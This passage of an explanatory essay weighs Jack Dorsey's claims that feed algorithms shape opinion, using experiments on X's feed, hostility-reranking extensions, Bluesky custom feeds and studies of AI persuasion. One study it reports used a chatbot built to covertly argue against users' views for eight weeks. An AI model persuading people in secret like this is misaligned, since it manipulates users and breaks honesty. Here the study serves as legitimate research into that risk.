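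The purpose he gives, making sure that customers can pay their rent and never run out of money, is a good one. But Block also lends to people who are short of cash, and the volume of new loans through Cash App Borrow more than tripled in the year to the end of 2025. The shareholder letter does not describe Moneybot recommending these loans. Block still has a financial interest in what Moneybot suggests, much as Twitter had in what it showed users.

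Dorsey wants customers to be able to build their own features on top of Block's services, which is close to what he asked of X. He also still worries about people who hand over some of their thinking to AI, and told the podcast that they will be more likely to "default to what these things are suggesting". When Block tested Moneybot, more than 70% of the active customers who used it began with a prompt that Moneybot had suggested.

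## Evidence on influence and on user choice

To test Dorsey's claim that feeds program people, researchers can randomly assign users to different feeds. If the groups' opinions then differ by more than chance is likely to explain, the feed caused the difference. In the football example, the feed changed while the user's tastes stayed the same, so the main question is whether real users change too.

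### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The most direct test took place on X in the summer of 2023. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, recruited American users through the polling company YouGov, without X's help. Users could choose between the default algorithmic feed and a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed, newest first. Before the experiment, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people finished.

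Some participants had to switch feeds and others kept the one they had, so the researchers could measure the effects of both starting and stopping use of X's algorithm.

Starting had an effect. Among the 1,206 people who came from the chronological feed, those who moved to the algorithm were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable (about 25% against 20%). They were also 7.4 points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Over all the questions on policy and current news, their answers moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. (A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers normally spread, and 0.12 is a small shift.)

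Turning the algorithm off had no detectable effect on any of these opinions. The group that began with it on had 3,759 people, three times as many as the other group, so a shortage of participants does not explain the result.

Gauthier and colleagues think much of the difference comes from the accounts people chose to follow. X's algorithm showed a somewhat larger number of conservative posts than the chronological feed did, and more posts by political activists. News organisations supplied 11% of posts in the algorithmic feed, compared with 27% in the chronological one. People who started using the algorithm began to follow more conservative activists, and they would still be following those accounts after turning it off. In a small subsample, their chronological feeds afterwards contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

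This complicates the idea of a marketplace of algorithms, because a user who switches to a new algorithm keeps a list of accounts that the old one helped shape. Any algorithm that uses the list will still reflect some of the old one's influence.

Another possible explanation is that people who had actively chosen the chronological feed differ from everyone else, for example by caring more about control, and react differently to the same posts. The researchers adjusted for age, education and similar traits, but could not rule out differences in personality.

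The conservative lean predates Musk's ownership. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) used an experiment in which Twitter had kept nearly two million daily users on a chronological feed for comparison. In six of the seven countries studied, the algorithm amplified politicians of the mainstream right more than those of the mainstream left. The paper came out while Dorsey was still chief executive. It measured amplification and did not test whether anyone's opinions changed.

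"Programmed" is too strong a word for the effects of X's algorithm. If a hundred people like those in the study started using it, five or six more of them would call the Trump investigations unacceptable. Participants' party loyalties did not measurably change. The shift seems to have come from Republicans and independents, who were apparently already receptive, while Democrats barely moved, although the sample was too small to be sure that the groups differed.

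### Changing one ingredient

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization*, Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024) left X's algorithm running and had participants install a browser extension that intercepted the feed before it reached the screen. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, such as animosity towards the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and the extension altered posts that expressed at least four.

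The extension pushed these hostile posts far down the feed in one experiment, with 727 people, and added more of them in the other, with 529 people. Both experiments had a control group whose feed order was unchanged. The changes ran for seven days during the 2024 presidential campaign, after three days of ordinary use. *Science* published a later version of the work in 2025.

Participants rated their feelings towards the opposing party from 0 degrees (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts ended up 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more ended up 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each shift to about three years of the long-run change in hostility between American parties. The first estimate is imprecise, with a plausible range of 0.15 to 4.06 degrees, and that effect required a 91% cut in hostile posts. People reported less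 anger and sadness while scrolling through the calmer feed, but a survey after the experiment found no clear difference.

The extension resembles Wolfram's "constraint provider", an outsider who imposes a rule on a platform's ranking. It worked without X's cooperation and added about three seconds to the feed's first load. But it only worked in a desktop browser, and it could push down only posts that X had already selected. Anyone who lays an algorithm over an existing network, as Dorsey suggested, will also be limited to the posts the network selects, unless the network gives access to all its posts.

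About 74% of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X, though some of them were in control groups, where no effect was expected. The figure should still worry supporters of a marketplace of algorithms, because users who cannot tell two rankings apart will struggle to pick the better one.

### Why the results differ

When Dorsey spoke in Oslo, the best-known experiment on the subject was evidence against his view. Guess and colleagues (2023) worked with Meta during the 2020 American election to move Facebook and Instagram users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one. According to Gauthier and colleagues, the users spent less time on the platforms and saw different political content, but their attitudes and polarization did not detectably change.

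The Meta experiment tested only what happens when people stop using an algorithm. Stopping had no effect in the newer experiment on X either, so the two results are consistent. The Meta result was weaker evidence against Dorsey's claim than it seemed, because the participants had already spent years with the algorithm.

| Change to the feed | People who finished | Length | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
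| X's algorithm switched on | 1,206 | 7 weeks | Opinions on policy and news 0.12 standard deviations more conservative; no change in feelings about the parties |
| X's algorithm switched off | 3,759 | 7 weeks | No detectable change in either |
| Fewer hostile political posts on X | 727 | 1 week | 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party |
| More hostile political posts on X | 529 | 1 week | 2.48 degrees colder towards the other party |

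The findings on feelings about the other party are harder to reconcile. Piccardi and colleagues found a change within a week, while Gauthier and colleagues found none in seven weeks. The most likely reason is that the studies altered different things. Switching X's algorithm on changes many features of a feed by modest amounts, whereas Piccardi and colleagues' extension removed nearly all of one kind of post. They also recruited during a campaign and accepted only people whose feeds were at least 5% political.

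So "the algorithm" is too broad a name for the cause. A ranking can reduce partisan hostility or leave it unchanged, depending on how its designer sets it up. This supports Dorsey's view that it matters who designs it.

### Changed opinions and agency

People change their minds for good reasons as well as bad ones. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses that process by deceiving them. A woman who discovers a new account through the algorithm, weighs its arguments and agrees with them has used her agency, but she may give the same survey answer as someone who saw one claim fifty times and never saw the reply.

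X's feed does not fit neatly into either of Simon's categories. It determines which arguments a person sees, but adds no arguments or lies of its own. The fall in posts from news organisations is some reason for concern because it gave users fewer chances to see reporting that contradicted the activists, but it does not prove that anyone reasoned badly. To measure agency, a researcher would have to show people how their posts had been selected and then ask whether they still stood by their new opinions.

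The people who had already chosen the chronological feed are the most useful case for Dorsey's argument. On average, those the researchers left on that feed kept their views, while those moved to the algorithmic feed shifted theirs, so the choice of feed affected what they thought. If leaving the algorithm has little effect because users still follow the accounts they found through it, choosing the chronological feed also does more good before someone has used the algorithm than after.

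### Covert and open persuasion by chatbots

Hetzner added to Dorsey's warning about AI, writing that it would influence people's thinking at a subconscious level. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) came close to testing this. The researchers gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. For one group, the chatbot secretly argued against the user's existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. A second group had an ordinary chatbot, and a third had an ordinary chatbot followed by a single conversation in which it openly tried to persuade them.

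Eight weeks of covert argument moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, equivalent to 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. The one open conversation moved it by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which AI shifted views 4.6 points further than elite competitive debaters did and was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. Its lead over the debaters disappeared when the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length. This suggests that it outperformed them mostly by supplying more information, which people can at least inspect.

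The covert chatbot probably had so little effect because it could influence users only when the policy came up in conversation. Few people discuss a given economic policy with a chatbot every day, whereas about half the posts that Gauthier and colleagues collected from X were political. They found that the feed had an effect of 0.12 standard deviations, over three times the covert chatbot's, though the comparison is rough because the two studies covered different issues. On this evidence, a feed is better suited to quiet influence than a chatbot.

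Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the large effects seen in studies have not appeared outside them. Velez and colleagues suggest that one reason is that a chatbot cannot force users to sit through an openly persuasive conversation. But a company with hundreds of millions of users could tip a close vote with even a one-point effect. It could also program its chatbot to raise the topic first, which the covert chatbot in the experiment did not do.

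These experiments count against Hetzner's addition but leave Dorsey's own worry, about dependence on tools that people cannot check, where it was.

### How many people choose another feed

Bluesky offers the largest trial so far of what Dorsey proposed. Since 2023, anyone there has been able to build a "custom feed", an algorithm that other users can add to their app. Users have many to choose from. *Middleware for Feed Recommendation in Practice* (Zhou, Wang and Zhang, 2026) draws on data from 88,302 of these feeds and interviews with 24 people who make them.

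Demand is much harder to measure. Bluesky's protocol publishes the likes a feed receives but doesn't show when someone pins or opens it, so Zhou and colleagues had to count likes. Only 49,069 feeds had any likes, half of those had three or fewer, and just 121 had more than a thousand.

Custom feeds received about 1.3 million likes in total. Even if each like came from a different person, only about 4% of the 33 million accounts in the data would have liked a custom feed. Many of those accounts are dormant, however. *Bluesky lost half its active users* (Lagidze, 2026) reports estimates that the mobile app had 10.7 million monthly users in the spring of 2026, down from 22.1 million at the end of 2024. The maximum share is about 12% if calculated from the 10.7 million, although some of the people who liked a feed have presumably left.

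Likes can also understate use. One creator, whose feed has more than 10,000 likes, told Zhou and colleagues that the feed had to serve "a million people at once" during major events. No feed in the data had more than about 51,000 likes. If the creator is right, at least about 19 in 20 of those people had never liked the feed. The share of Bluesky users who regularly read a custom feed could therefore be far above 12% or well below it. Bluesky could measure this share, because its servers request the posts each time a user opens a custom feed.

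In *Paper Skygest*, Greenwood and Garg (2026) report usage figures for a feed they built and run, which shows researchers the academic papers mentioned by people they follow. It averaged 1,029 users a day in its first six months, without advertising. About half of the people who tried it more than five times hardly came back after the first week, while the rest used it almost as much in the sixteenth week as in the second. Users interacted more with posts about research after they adopted it, and one was glad to have it because her home feed "had descended into full politics".

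That user is a good example of what Dorsey had in mind. She wanted something the standard feed didn't give her, and she found an algorithm that did. But academics who install a research feed are unusually motivated, so we can't infer much about everyone else from a thousand of them.

### Defaults and the most popular alternative

On X in 2023, three in four study participants were on the default feed even though they could switch with one tap. The quarter who had switched were older, better educated and more interested in hard news. People who already pay attention to their feeds might likewise benefit most from a wider choice of algorithms.

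Bluesky users can also make the chronological feed their main one and remove Discover, the company's default algorithmic feed, according to *A complete guide to Bluesky* (Suder, 2024). Feed creators told Zhou and colleagues that new users have no idea custom feeds exist. One complained that the app's list of suggestions still showed the same top feeds as two years earlier. Bluesky has also had data on clicks and views for Discover that outside feed creators lacked, although it has begun to share some of it. BusinessGhana's *Bluesky teases 2026 roadmap* reports that the company's plans for 2026 emphasised improving Discover.

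Nostr has no company that could set one default for the whole network. Each app still needs a default view when it opens, so its developer chooses what people see if they never change it.

The most-liked custom feed on Bluesky is For You, which has 53,800 likes according to bskycheck's *Top Bluesky Custom Feeds This Week*. It finds people who liked the same posts as the user and shows other posts they have liked. Zhou and colleagues see its success as a return to the personalised feeds of the big platforms. Their view is reasonable, since users who could have chosen almost any algorithm favoured one that learns from their behaviour. Dorsey might not mind, since he objected mainly to a single company's control, and For You belongs to an independent developer and users can drop it at any time.

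Some people do want to see how their feed is ranked. AT Protocol's *MySky* describes a Bluesky feed, launched in September 2026, with a settings panel that shows the entire ranking process as it runs. This is close to the transparent filter Masnick hoped for, though his doubt about how many people want to adjust settings applies to it too.

The evidence from Bluesky fits some of Shalizi's doubts about the market better than others. He expected outside providers to chase clicks for a share of the advertising money, but there is hardly any money to earn on Bluesky. The creator of one of the largest news feeds earned between $2,000 and $3,000 in a year and gave away about half. Most creators are unpaid hobbyists, and the developer of one popular feed-building tool says donations no longer cover its server costs. Shalizi was closer to right about size, since a single tool, SkyFeed, hosted 85%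 of all custom feeds in 2024.

### Testing the claim about five companies

Hackenburg and colleagues ran their experiments on attitudes with models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, all companies on Hetzner's list. They wanted the most persuasive AI they could get, so they used models from the companies Dorsey was probably warning about. Their results don't show whether an open-weight model would have done as well.

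Dorsey's claim depends partly on how far the best model anyone can download trails the best closed model available on the same day. If the gap is a few months, most people could leave the five companies and lose little, because a model that far behind can still summarise a report or draft a letter. A firm like Block, which cut its staff because of what the newest models could do, would lose more. It also matters who makes the downloadable model. DeepSeek's R1 came from outside the five companies, but users who depend on DeepSeek for the next version have only changed supplier.

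A performance gap between closed and free models would not measure how much people depend on the closed ones. People may stay with a closed model that is no better than a free one because they are used to it and their files and colleagues are already there, just as most X users stayed on the default feed.

### Causes and uptake

The newer experiments, on X and with chatbots, lasted about eight weeks at most. They can establish that a ranking or a conversation caused a change in that time, but Dorsey was talking about habits that build up over years. The Bluesky figures cover longer periods and people who chose to join. They show what those people used, but a person may open a feed every day without benefiting from it.

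Studies of custom feeds could combine the two kinds of evidence. Greenwood and Garg point out that researchers can now randomly vary a feed that people already use by choice, without needing a platform's permission. A year-long trial in which people tried both versions and then said which they wanted to keep would come much closer to measuring agency than a survey of political opinions can.
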